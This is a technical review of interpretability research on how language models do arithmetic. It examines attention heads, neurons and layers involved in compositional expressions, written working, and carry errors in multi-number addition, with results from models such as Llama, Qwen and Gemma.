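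The 32 forms of expression fell into three groups:

| Reading of the intermediate result | Number of forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls as the final result becomes clearer | 9 | a + (b × c), (a + b) + c |
| Rises together with the final result | 16 | a × (b + c), (a − b) − c |
| Hardly changes | 7 | (a + b) × c, a − (b + c) |

The rise and fall suggests that the model computes the intermediate result and then turns it into the answer. For 3 + (4 × 5), this would mean computing 20 and then 23, both at the last position. An addition neuron in a late layer could then receive the 20 needed for the sum. But (3 + 4) × 5 shows no such pattern, so these readings don't show whether the model computes 7 on the way to 35.

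The pattern depends heavily on the last operation. Seven of the eight forms that end with an addition are in the rise-and-fall group, compared with two of the other 24. The reading method may be one reason. If the second prompt keeps the operators of the original, as "0 + (0 − 0) =" does, adding zero leaves an intermediate result unchanged, while multiplying by zero turns it into zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found similar trends when they converted the vectors directly into tokens, without a second prompt.

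The trends were also similar when the problem was written as a question, a pair of equations or a short story about a share price, although final results were harder to read in the stories. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar trend.

### Removing the heads that supply each step

Reading an intermediate result inside the model shows that the result is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues removed attention heads while the model solved expressions of the form (a − b) + (c − d). They chose this form because the model was poor at multiplication and division in expressions with three operators. With no heads removed, the values of the two brackets first became readable around layers 32 to 33, and the answer around layer 36.

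The researchers identified the late heads that contribute most to the MLP in layer 33 and those that contribute most to the MLP in layer 36. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a different expression and repeated the readings:

| Heads replaced | a − b readable | c − d readable | Final result readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Top 16 for layer 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
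| Top 32 for layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Top 16 for layer 36 | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Top 32 for layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Replacing the heads for layer 36 damaged the final result but left both intermediate results intact. Replacing the heads for layer 33 damaged all three results. This is consistent with layer 33 computing the brackets and layer 36 combining their results. Layer 33's MLP is also the most important positive input to layer 36's MLP.

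Another possible explanation for the experiment is that later layers need the operands that the heads for layer 33 bring to the last position, but for reasons unrelated to the intermediate results. The final result would then get worse even if the model never used a − b. The ordinary run gives this some support. The final result was readable on 81% of prompts and a − b on only 47%, so on at least 34% of prompts the final result was readable but a − b was not. Either the method often misses a − b or the model can sometimes reach the final result without it.

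It is also unclear how all the necessary numbers reach layer 33. Computing a − b requires both a and b, but the two most important heads for layer 33 attend to b and d, while those for layer 36 attend to a and c. Earlier heads may already have copied information about a to the position of b, which would fit the role that Li and colleagues give to early heads. Less important heads could also copy a directly to the last position.

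### Training the important components

Li and colleagues also tested whether the components they had identified are useful for training. They gave each head and MLP its own learning rate, in proportion to its estimated importance, so that training changed the most important components most. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on expressions with two or three operations and tested it on longer ones:

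| Training method | 4 operations | 5 operations | 6 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| Same learning rate for the whole model | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, training only key components | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Learning rate based on importance | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

The importance-based method beat ordinary training by 9 to 15 points, and the advantage held in Llama 3.2 and other small Qwen2.5 models. Lowering the learning rate for the whole model didn't close the gap, so a lower average learning rate doesn't fully explain the advantage.

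The problems were easy in that every operand, intermediate result and answer was a single digit. A random guess would be right about 10% of the time, compared with the reported 33% for seven operations. The researchers also don't report a control that assigned the same learning rates to components at random, so some of the benefit could come from having varied rates. Because each component keeps the same learning rate for every expression, the results provide little evidence about units for particular operators.

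### Why operator-specific heads don't imply operator-specific neurons

A model could have separate heads for each operator but share neurons across operators, because a neuron at the last position responds to the combined output of many heads and earlier MLPs. If one head supplies information about addition and another about multiplication, the same neuron could still promote 12 for both 5 + 7 and 3 × 4.

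Yu and Ananiadou found neurons that seem to work like this. To learn why head 22 in layer 17 of Llama-7B matters for addition, they compared each neuron's contribution to "3 + 5 =" with and without the head. Removing the head cut the activation of one of the most affected neurons, in layer 28, from 6.21 to 0.95. This neuron most strongly promotes the tokens "8", "eight", "VIII" and words for eight in other languages. The head is largely specific to addition and subtraction, but the neuron appears to be specific to the answer 8. It could be just as useful for 2 × 4, although the researchers didn't test that.

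When the analysis was repeated on all one-digit additions and subtractions, with a new list of neurons chosen for each problem, setting the top 99 neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 100%. Removing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by only 3.9%. The top neurons are clearly important, but because each problem had its own list, we can't tell from this result which neurons serve addition in general.

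In another experiment, the researchers pooled the top 500 neurons for every one-digit problem across all four operations. The pool contained about 5% of the neurons in the last 15 layers. They removed the rest and fine-tuned the model on two-digit problems by adding a small set of trainable weights. Accuracy reached 82.3%, compared with 89.3% with all neurons kept and 17.1% with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen on simple problems can therefore support harder problems, at least after fine-tuning. Because the pool mixes the four operations, the experiment doesn't show whether the same neurons served more than one operation.

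Conversely, the two heads that copy operands in Llama 3 could serve every operator, while each operator uses different neurons for the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neuron sets for different operators partly overlap, which is consistent with some units being shared and others separate.

Li and colleagues treated each MLP as one unit, so their results don't show whether layer 33 uses one set of neurons for + and another for ×, or the same neurons with different activations.

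### The missing neuron test

A direct test would select neurons on single-operator prompts, then record or ablate the same neurons on mixed expressions. No study in the literature examined does this. Several come close, but each lacks either the neurons or the mixed expressions:

| Study | Units examined | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ananiadou | Heads and neurons | Two numbers, one operator |
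| Baeumel and colleagues (digit circuits) | Neurons | Two numbers, one operator |
| Naganna and colleagues | Neurons | Two numbers, as symbols, code or word problems |
| Feucht and colleagues | Neurons | Two-number sums, months, weekdays and hours |
| Kisako and colleagues | Connections between heads and MLPs | Three numbers, with all operators in one dataset |
| Li and colleagues | Heads, MLP layers and connections | Three or more numbers, grouped by operator |

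Combining the existing results can't fill this gap, because they come from different models. The best-studied addition neurons are in Llama 3 and 3.1 8B, while the comparison of ten operator combinations comes from Qwen2.5-14B. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 neurons in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues ran their attribution method on the Instruct version of that model, but reported how well the selected connections perform only for +, −, × and ÷ separately, not for the ten combinations.

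## How does a model carry out two operations in one pass?

To answer "3 + 4 × 5 =" with its next token, a model has to do a multiplication and an addition in a single pass. The addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B can help only if the model has computed 4 × 5 = 20 before that layer, so whether it can reuse them depends on when and where it carries out each step.

### What a neuron can do in one pass

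The layers run in order, so a neuron in layer 18 has only one activation at the "=" position in each pass. If that activation helps to add 3 and 4, the neuron can't act again in that pass once the sum, 7, is available.

A neuron has a separate activation at each position, so it could add one pair of numbers at the "4" and another at the "=". But within one pass, no neuron can work on a number that depends on its own output. Attention in layer 18 runs before that layer's MLP, so anything a layer 18 neuron writes at the "4" can reach the "=" only in layer 19 or later, after the neuron has already run there.

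Whether the layer-18 neurons could do every addition in an expression depends on its structure. In (3 + 4) × 5, they could add 3 and 4 as they do in a plain sum, leaving later layers to multiply 7 by 5. In 3 + 4 × 5, they could add 3 and 20 if earlier layers had already multiplied 4 by 5. Computing 3 + 4 + 5 step by step takes two additions, and the second would need different neurons in a later layer. In (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), neither addition depends on the other, so the same neurons could do both at different token positions.

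A later layer may also lack the ability that the second step requires. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Hopping Too Late*, using two-step factual questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could read the first result (John Lennon in this example) at the position of "Imagine" in 46% of cases, on average from about layer 9. They could read the final answer at the last position in 74% of cases, from about layer 13 or 14.

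They then took questions that models got wrong despite knowing both facts, and copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. This gave the model extra layers to work with, and up to 66% of the questions were answered correctly with at least one choice of layers. Some of these successes may be luck, since the best choice was counted for each question. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) added a control that copied a vector from a prompt with a different answer. In the first run, copying from layer 16 to layer 13 succeeded in 36.7% of cases, compared with 29.0% for the control. In the second run, the rates were 38.8% and 36.0%, and a different pair of layers did better. These effects are too small and unstable to show where the second step happens.

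In arithmetic, the equivalent failure would be a model that correctly computes 20, but only after its addition neurons have run.

### Four possible routes

A model could answer 3 + 4 × 5 in at least four ways, with different consequences for the neurons in layer 18:

| Route | How the model gets to 23 | Could the layer-18 neurons add 3 and 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier position | It computes 20 at the "5", and attention copies it to the "=" | Yes, if the 20 arrives by layer 18 |
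| Successive layers | At the "=", some neurons compute 20 and later ones add 3 | Only if the multiplication finishes before layer 18 |
| Joint calculation | Neurons respond to combinations of 3, 4 and 5, without ever producing 20 | No, because there is no 20 to add |
| Written working | It outputs 20 as a token and adds 3 in a later pass | Yes |

The first route works better for some expressions than others because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. At the "4" in 3 + 4 × 5, the model hasn't yet reached the multiplication sign, so adding 3 and 4 there would be premature. By the "5", it has the information to compute 4 × 5. In (3 + 4) × 5, it could compute 7 at the closing bracket.

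Transformers can learn to carry out several operations in one pass. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a". When the steps always came in order, the network computed each result at the end of its step and passed it on to the next. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, though it had trained on neither length. When the researchers stopped each token from using information from outside its own six-token step, the network could no longer solve the problems.

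### Does the model calculate before it reaches the "="?

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) tested how little communication between positions Llama-3-8B needs to solve problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 in one pass. Operands ranged from 0 to 100 and answers from 0 to 999. The researchers developed one intervention to block early calculation at each position and another to control when information moves between positions.

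The first, context-aware mean ablation, replaces a vector with an average:

new vector at position t = average vector at t over prompts with the same token at t

For the "20" in 42 + 20 − 15, the average is taken over prompts that have 20 in the same place but different numbers before it. The average keeps general information, such as 20 being the second number in this kind of expression, but loses anything specific to 42. If the model had already computed 62 at that point, substituting the average would erase it.

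The second, attention-based peeking, controls which positions each token can read from in a given layer. It sets the attention scores for all other positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The researchers always left the marker at the start of the prompt readable, because the model fails without it.

With these interventions, they reduced the model to three stages (numbering its layers from 0 to 31):

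1. In layers 0 to 14, no position receives information about the particular numbers at other positions.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last position can read from all the others, which can read only from themselves.
3. In layers 17 to 31, the last position works alone.

On A + B + C, the reduced model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves, a faithfulness of 0.995. This measure counts correct answers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' faithfulness measure compares logits. Performance collapsed if the waiting period was one layer longer or if the last position could read from the others only in layer 15.

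The results for all four combinations of plus and minus were:

| Expression | Llama-3-8B: accuracy of full model | Llama-3-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy of full model | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 0.995 | 99.8% | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 0.944 | 95.6% | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 0.312 | 97.7% | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 0.995 | 95.6% | 0.983 |

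The weak result is for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, where the reduced model kept fewer than a third of the correct answers. The full model also does poorly on these problems, and the researchers suggest that it may not solve them consistently. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't have this difficulty, so the form of the expression can't fully explain the weak result.

Layers 15 and 16 matter in the full Llama-3-8B too. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the others in layer 15 alone, accuracy fell sharply on every task. Doing the same in layer 16 lowered accuracy on all but two tasks. Removing 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers left accuracy on A + B + C at 98.8%. Of the remaining five heads, one in layer 16 attends to the first operand, and two in layer 15 attend to the second and third.

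This is good evidence that Llama doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier position and store it there. It is weaker evidence about what the full model normally does, because that model might compute the sum in both places. The researchers note that the correct answer becomes readable at around layer 24 in both the full and reduced models, which suggests they use the same method.

The choice of operators is a bigger limitation for compositional arithmetic. All the three-number problems used only plus and minus, so a model could combine the three signed numbers at once, without an intermediate result. That isn't possible for 3 + 4 × 5, where the 3 has to be added to a product. Mamidanna and colleagues tested multiplication with two numbers, but faithfulness was lower than for two-number addition. It was 0.710 compared with 0.854 in Llama-3-8B, and 0.503 compared with 0.771 in Llama-3.1-8B.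 Multiplication may therefore rely more on the early exchanges between positions that the reduced model lacks.

Those exchanges are also essential for some question formats. The reduced Llama-3-8B kept every correct answer on prompts such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but almost none on word problems (0.5%) or Python code (0.1%). The model presumably needs its early layers to identify which numbers to add.

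*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested more directly whether Qwen2.5-7B stores a result at an earlier position. The problems had the form "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?", and the model had to answer immediately. If the model computed b = 5 as soon as it could, it would store the 5 at the position of the "3", the last number in b's equation.

To check this, Shalev Merin took pairs of problems that differed only in the first number of that equation, such as 2 + 3 and 4 + 3. If the vectors at the "3" contain the value of b, replacing them with those from the other problem should change the answer. This replacement produced the other problem's answer in only about 7% of pairs, while replacing the vectors at the "2" did so in 99.8%. Replacing the vectors at five later positions, up to the one just before the answer position, produced it in about 8%. So Qwen seems to carry most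 of the information as separate operands until very late. This test also used only additions and subtractions with single-digit numbers.

### Does an intermediate result appear along the way?

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-3B on mixed expressions, which those experiments did not include. Each prompt combined addition or subtraction with multiplication or division. The operands were single digits, and every intermediate result was a positive whole number.

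Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used the logit lens on the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly. This method reads a predicted token from the residual stream after each layer. For 2 + 3 × 3, they looked for "9" or "nine" before the final answer, 11. The intermediate result was the top prediction at some layer on 2,799 prompts, or 63.6%. It appeared between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19.

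The researchers also found that whenever an intermediate result became the top prediction, it first did so after the layer's MLP, not after its attention step. This fits the idea that neurons compute the result from numbers that attention has already fetched, but the study doesn't identify which neurons do this.

With the attention output removed from the whole of layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the prompts wrong. Removing it from layer 1, 5 or 7 instead gave error rates of 42.2%, 21.1% and 24.2% respectively, and removing it after layer 19 had little effect. The layer 0 result is weak evidence about arithmetic in particular, because losing the first attention step probably damages almost everything a model does.

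### How strong is the evidence for separate steps?

The small operands make the 63.6% hard to interpret, because an intermediate result is often the same as a number in the prompt. For example, multiplying or dividing by 1 returns the other operand. Of the 81 multiplications of two numbers from 1 to 9, 17 give a product equal to one of the operands. The same is true of 11 of the 23 divisions with a whole-number answer. In these cases, the logit lens may be showing a number copied from the prompt rather than one the model calculated.

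The study also lacks a baseline for other plausible numbers. For 2 + 3 × 3, it would help to know how often the lens shows 5, the sum of the first two operands, which the model shouldn't need. If 5 appeared nearly as often as 9, seeing 9 would be weak evidence of an intermediate step. Still, copying an operand can't explain the cases where the intermediate result is absent from the prompt, and the result appears only after the MLP, as we would expect if the model calculated it.

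A second finding is less convincing. Linear probes trained to predict the intermediate result already had high R² scores (the share of variation they explain) after layer 0, but this may only mean that the operands are readable. Across the 81 multiplications, the formula 5b + 5c − 25 explains 88% of the variation in b × c without multiplying b by c. Shalev Merin's experiments show that this is a practical concern, because probes at the last position can detect traces of even irrelevant numbers in a problem.

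Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tested whether the model represents precedence. They trained a probe on the vectors at the operator signs, just after the attention step in layer 0, to predict whether each operator comes first or second. It was right on 100% of the test examples.

But the probe may have learned something simpler than precedence. In the example pair, (2 + 3) × 4 and (2 × 3) + 4, the leftmost operator is always evaluated first, so knowing its position is enough. The probe should also be unable to distinguish 2 × 3 + 4 from 2 × (3 + 4) at the multiplication sign, because the text up to there is identical and so the vectors must be too, unless the tokenizer joins the sign and the bracket into one token. A perfect score therefore suggests that the test set contained easier cues.

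The final experiment tried to change the order of operations by swapping parts of the vectors for the two operators. For 2 + 3 × 3, it worked as follows:

1. Swap one number between the vectors for "+" and "×" at layer 0, and measure how much this raises the logit of 15, the answer from working left to right.
2. Repeat this for every number in the vectors, and rank them by their effect.
3. Swap the highest-ranked numbers together, adding more until the model answers 15.

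The researchers report that the swaps changed the top prediction in several cases, and show two, 2 + 3 × 3 and 4 + 8 ÷ 4. The swaps affect the answer, but the procedure chooses them because they make one specific wrong answer more likely on one specific prompt. With thousands of numbers to choose from, a similar search might also find swaps that produce 14 or 16 for 2 + 3 × 3. A control with an arbitrary wrong answer, or a test of the same swaps on new prompts, would show whether they affect precedence.

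### How both findings can be true

Mamidanna and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against the step-by-step processing across layers that Biran and colleagues found for facts. But the experiment limits where the calculation can happen without showing how many steps it takes. The interventions left layers 17 to 31 intact at the last position, so the model could have computed 42 + 20 = 62 in one of those layers and 62 − 15 = 47 in a later one.

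The two studies are therefore compatible. The model may do little arithmetic at earlier positions, collect the operands at the "=", and then calculate there in successive layers. Li and colleagues' experiments on layers 33 and 36 of Qwen2.5-14B suggest a similar sequence. Removing attention after layer 19 in Llama 3.2-3B has a small effect, which also fits this account, since the last position would already have the operands by then. However, nobody has applied both sets of tests to the same model and expressions.

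Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) report evidence in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that seems to conflict with the idea that a model carries out the steps one after another. They reasoned that if each step uses the result of the one before, the operands for later steps should matter until later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the vector at one position with an uninformative average, trying each layer in turn. On an arithmetic question, every operand mattered until about the middle of the model, whichever step it belonged to. They concluded that the model wasn't composing the steps.

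But this test shows only when the rest of the model stops reading from an operand's position. If the last position collects all the operands in layers 15 and 16 and then uses nothing more from other positions, the operand positions will all stop affecting the answer at about the same layer, however many steps follow.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with successive steps. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, although the layers in that half still mattered for the prediction. If one layer computed 20 and a later one added 3, skipping the first should change what the second computes. But the measurements came from ten GSM8K problems, whose solutions normally include written working, so few of the predicted tokens may have required two operations without the intermediate result written down.

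The order in which operands arrive could matter for the addition neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the heads that carry the second and third operands of A + B + C to the "=" are in layer 15, while the head for the first is in layer 16. If the model uses the same heads for 3 + 4 × 5, the 4 and 5 reach the "=" before the 3. The MLPs in layers 15 to 17 could then compute 20 before layer 18 adds the 3. This is speculative, since Mamidanna and colleagues didn't trace these heads in expressions with multiplication.

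The logit lens can't establish when a model calculates a result, because the result can become visible in the lens only later. Feucht and colleagues could isolate the sum of two numbers just after layer 18's MLP, but Mamidanna and colleagues saw correct answers emerge clearly only around layer 24. An intermediate result that first appears in the lens at layer 18 or 19 may therefore have been present several layers earlier.

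### Could the model skip the intermediate result?

A model could still carry out both operations jointly, especially when they are addition and subtraction. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps in their training data, GPT-2 no longer learned to work step by step and instead combined the visible numbers directly. This works for "b = a + 5, a = 1 + 4", because the model can add 5, 1 and 4 in any order, but it fails for "b = 5 − a, a = 1 + 4", where the 1 and the 4 must both be subtracted although neither has a minus sign. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of the time when the models had to answer without writing out their working.

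This shortcut doesn't extend easily to 3 + 4 × 5, because no choice of plus and minus signs in front of 3, 4 and 5 gives 23. A model could instead memorise the answers, because with operands from 1 to 9 there are at most 729 versions of each arrangement of operators and brackets. Larger operands would make memorisation less plausible, so the small numbers in Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues' dataset are also a limitation here.

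Shalev Merin also couldn't tell whether Qwen2.5-7B calculates in separate steps or jointly. The operands' positions mattered through layer 23 of 28, which leaves few layers for a sequence of steps. That result would also fit a memorised answer for each combination of operands.

### Writing the intermediate result down

Writing out the intermediate step removes the timing problem. Suppose the model writes "4 × 5 = 20, so 3 + 20 =". The 20 is now a token, available from layer 0 onwards, and the model computes every neuron's activation again at the new "=". If attention brings 3 and 20 to that position, the neurons in layer 18 can add them just as they would in a two-number prompt. For 3 + 4 + 5, the same neurons could add 3 and 4 in one pass, then 7 and 5 in another.

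Written steps help more as expressions get longer. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that no transformer of fixed depth can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length without them. The proof covers arithmetic modulo a prime number, assumes limited numerical precision and a network width that grows only polynomially with length, and relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. It doesn't rule out solving a short expression, such as 3 + 4 × 5, in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve.

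Experiments suggest that models do use written steps in this way. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and had them write out the solution. Before the models began writing, probes could read the value of B with 29% to 67% accuracy, depending on the model, and the value of A with 18% to 26%. As the models wrote out the solution, accuracy rose to at least 95% for B and at least 93% for A.

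In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing vectors at points in the written working often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the original problem had little effect. When the model wrote "A = 1 + 5", the 5 depended on the line "B = 5" that it had just written, not on "B = 2 + 3" in the problem. Each written result therefore became an input to the next calculation, which again involved only two numbers.

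Kudo and colleagues studied groups of layers, not neurons, so their results don't show whether the same neurons perform each addition. Researchers could test this by recording the layer-18 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B as it completes "4 × 5 = 20, so 3 + 20 =". If the model reuses its two-number method, these neurons' activations at the final "=" should resemble their activations on "3 + 20 =" alone, and removing the neurons should make the last step fail.

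## Does the method used for two numbers extend to longer sums?

Adding several numbers is the simplest kind of compositional arithmetic, and models can do it up to a point. Llama-3-8B answers 99.4% of sums of the form A + B + C correctly when each number is at most 100. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports an accuracy of about 50% on sums of seven two-digit numbers. There are about 10¹⁴ such sums, far too many for the model to have memorised.

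Accuracy falls quickly as more numbers are added. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on sums of up to eleven three-digit numbers. The model solved 99.2% of sums with two numbers, 95.5% with three, 59.5% with four and 11.0% with six. If it added one number at a time and got each step right 99.2% of the time, it would still solve about 96% of six-number sums.

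### Predicting a carry from the next column

Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma models write one digit per token, so the same neurons can act again for each digit. But language models write the answer from left to right, whereas people adding on paper start with the units column and carry leftwards. The model therefore needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, for example, it needs the carry from the tens column, which depends on the units column.

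Baeumel and colleagues propose that models use only the next column to the right. Suppose the digits in that column add up to t, and the largest carry it could receive is c. The model then picks at random between two values for the carry it passes on:

⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For two numbers, c is 1, and it rises to 2 for three numbers and 3 for four.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the tens column carries 1 whether or not the units column does. The rule gives a first digit of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column carries 1 only if the units column does. Here the rule's carry is a random guess, and half the time it gives a first digit of 3 instead of 4.

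Probing results give this some support. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit of a two-number sum, probes could read the answer's tens digit much more accurately than its units digit. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer.

Llama 3 writes up to three digits per token, so the researchers tested it on pairs of six-digit numbers, where the answer takes two tokens. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right on 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums where the hundreds column produced a carry directly, and 48% of sums where the carry began in the tens column and passed through the hundreds column, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

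### How well does the rule fit?

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule gets the hundreds digit right on 97% of two-number sums, but they treat every possible column sum as equally likely. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, and only 9 leaves the carry uncertain, so they count one uncertain case in 19. But 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. With random digits, the rule therefore has to guess on 10% of sums and gets 95% right overall. Each extra number, up to ten, makes it guess on another 10% of sums.

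The table compares both predictions with the models' accuracy on the hundreds digit, using prompts without a worked example:

| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | 79% | 83% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 6 | 77% | 75% | 64% | 66% |

The rule predicts the general decline in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy falls further below the prediction as the sums get longer. Baeumel and colleagues treat the prediction as an upper limit, and suspect that models do worse on the longest sums because they saw few of them in training.

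Accuracy fell even faster on the units digit, which doesn't depend on a carry, so poor lookahead can't be the only problem. With four numbers, Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right on 83% of sums but the units digit right on only 58%. At least a quarter of its answers therefore had the right hundreds digit and the wrong units digit. This suggests that adding the digits within a column also becomes less reliable.

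A closer test of the rule uses two-number sums whose tens digits add up to 9. In 246 + 155, the units column produces a carry, and in 256 + 142 it doesn't. A model that ignored the units digits couldn't distinguish the two cases. If it assumed a carry 60% of the time, it would be right on 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and whatever its habit, the two figures could not add up to more than 100%. The results were:

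| Model | Hundreds digit right, with a carry from the units | Hundreds digit right, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% |

The two figures total well over 100% for every model, so the models use the units digits, though unreliably. Accuracy was 96% to 100% when the tens digits summed to anything other than 9. Baeumel and colleagues are therefore right about which sums cause trouble, but these models don't strictly look only one digit ahead.

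### A noisy estimate of the carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute carry errors to noise. They gave Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit per token, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They saved the final-layer vectors for each digit up to the model's first mistake, so earlier errors couldn't affect the data.

They describe each column by two quantities. The raw sum is the total of the column's own digits, without any carry. The carry potential, Φ, measures what the columns to the right contribute:

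Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ is the raw sum of the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is therefore 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, which matches the correct sum of 651.

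Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. They assume the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A wrong carry is then likely only when Φ is close to a whole number. With σ = 0.05, the value they fitted to Qwen3-4B, the chance of a wrong carry is almost zero when Φ is 1.51, about 2% when it is 1.10 and 34% when it is 1.02.

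The model's errors follow this pattern, with peaks near 1 and 2 and few errors halfway between. The fitted curve explains 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. In a sample of 705 wrong digits, 93% were off by one, as we would expect from a carry that is too high or too low by 1.

For sums of four and five numbers, the fitted σ rose to 0.12 and 0.25. At 0.25, even a Φ of 1.5 leaves about a 5% chance of error. But because σ was fitted separately for each length, the formula describes how accuracy declines without explaining why longer sums are noisier.

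The final-layer vectors also form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster they separate by carry. For example, columns whose raw sum ends in 1 fall in the cluster for 1 if there is no carry, the cluster for 2 if the carry is 1, and the cluster for 3 if the carry is 2. Most errors lie between clusters.

To test whether this arrangement affects the answer, the researchers pushed vectors along the line from "4 with a carry of 1" to "5 with a carry of 2". In the four examples they show, smaller pushes were enough to change the output when Φ was close to 2. This is weak evidence about carrying, because the final-layer vector directly determines the output. Pushing it from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5 should favour 5 whatever the direction represents.

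### Correcting the wrong digits

Wen and colleagues then used probes to correct the model as it wrote. One probe reads the last digit of the raw sum, and the other estimates Φ. For each digit of the answer, the method works as follows:

1. Read the two quantities from the final-layer vector. Suppose they are 5 and 1.51.
2. List the carries that are possible if the estimate of Φ is off by up to 0.1. Between 1.41 and 1.61, the only possible carry is 1.
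3. Keep the model's digit if it equals the raw sum plus a possible carry, here 5 + 1 = 6. Otherwise, replace it with the raw sum plus the rounded-down Φ.

If the estimate of Φ were 1.95, carries of 1 and 2 would both be possible, so the method would keep either a 6 or a 7. This tolerance prevents the method from changing too many correct digits near a threshold.

In Qwen3-4B, the method corrected 30% of wrong digits and left 98% of correct digits unchanged. The table compares it with a simpler alternative, in which a single probe predicts the right digit and replaces the model's choice:

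| Model and length of numbers | Digits right, before and after | Whole answers right, before and after | Whole answers right with the simpler probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 86.3%, 89.6% | 28.1%, 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 10 digits | 72.9%, 84.9% | 31.7%, 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 93.3%, 94.6% | 56.3%, 57.1% | 64.4% |

The simpler probe produced more correct answers in two of the three models, so the gains alone don't favour the theory of carry potential. In a more informative experiment on Qwen3-4B, probes supplied both the raw sum and the carry, and 86.7% of digits were right with no tolerance. Replacing only the predicted raw sum with the true value raised this to 90.5%, and replacing only the predicted carry raised it to 96.0%. The carry is therefore harder to recover from the vector than the raw sum, which fits the idea that the carry causes most of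 the errors.

### Too little lookahead, or too much noise?

The two explanations often predict the same errors. In 147 + 255, the one-digit rule has to guess, and Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a noisy estimate could easily give the wrong carry too. The peaks near whole numbers don't distinguish the explanations either, because with three numbers the one-digit rule has to guess when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which puts Φ between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2. Limited lookahead may even cause some of the noise, since a model that gives too little weight to distant columns will estimate Φ badly.

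The two-number sums whose tens digits add up to 9 fit the noise explanation better than the one-digit rule. With σ = 0.05 and random units digits, the noise explanation predicts 68% accuracy when the units produce a carry and 76% when they don't. The one-digit rule predicts 50% for both. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The match may be partly luck, because σ came from a different model and longer sums, and each group contained only 100 sums.

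A better test would compare 147 + 255 with 151 + 251. Both sums equal 402 and have a Φ of 1.02 for the hundreds digit, but in the second, the tens digits add up to 10, so they determine the carry by themselves. The one-digit rule predicts errors only on the first sum, while the noise explanation predicts equally frequent errors on both. Baeumel and colleagues probably include cases like the second among their sums with a direct carry, but they don't report those cases separately.

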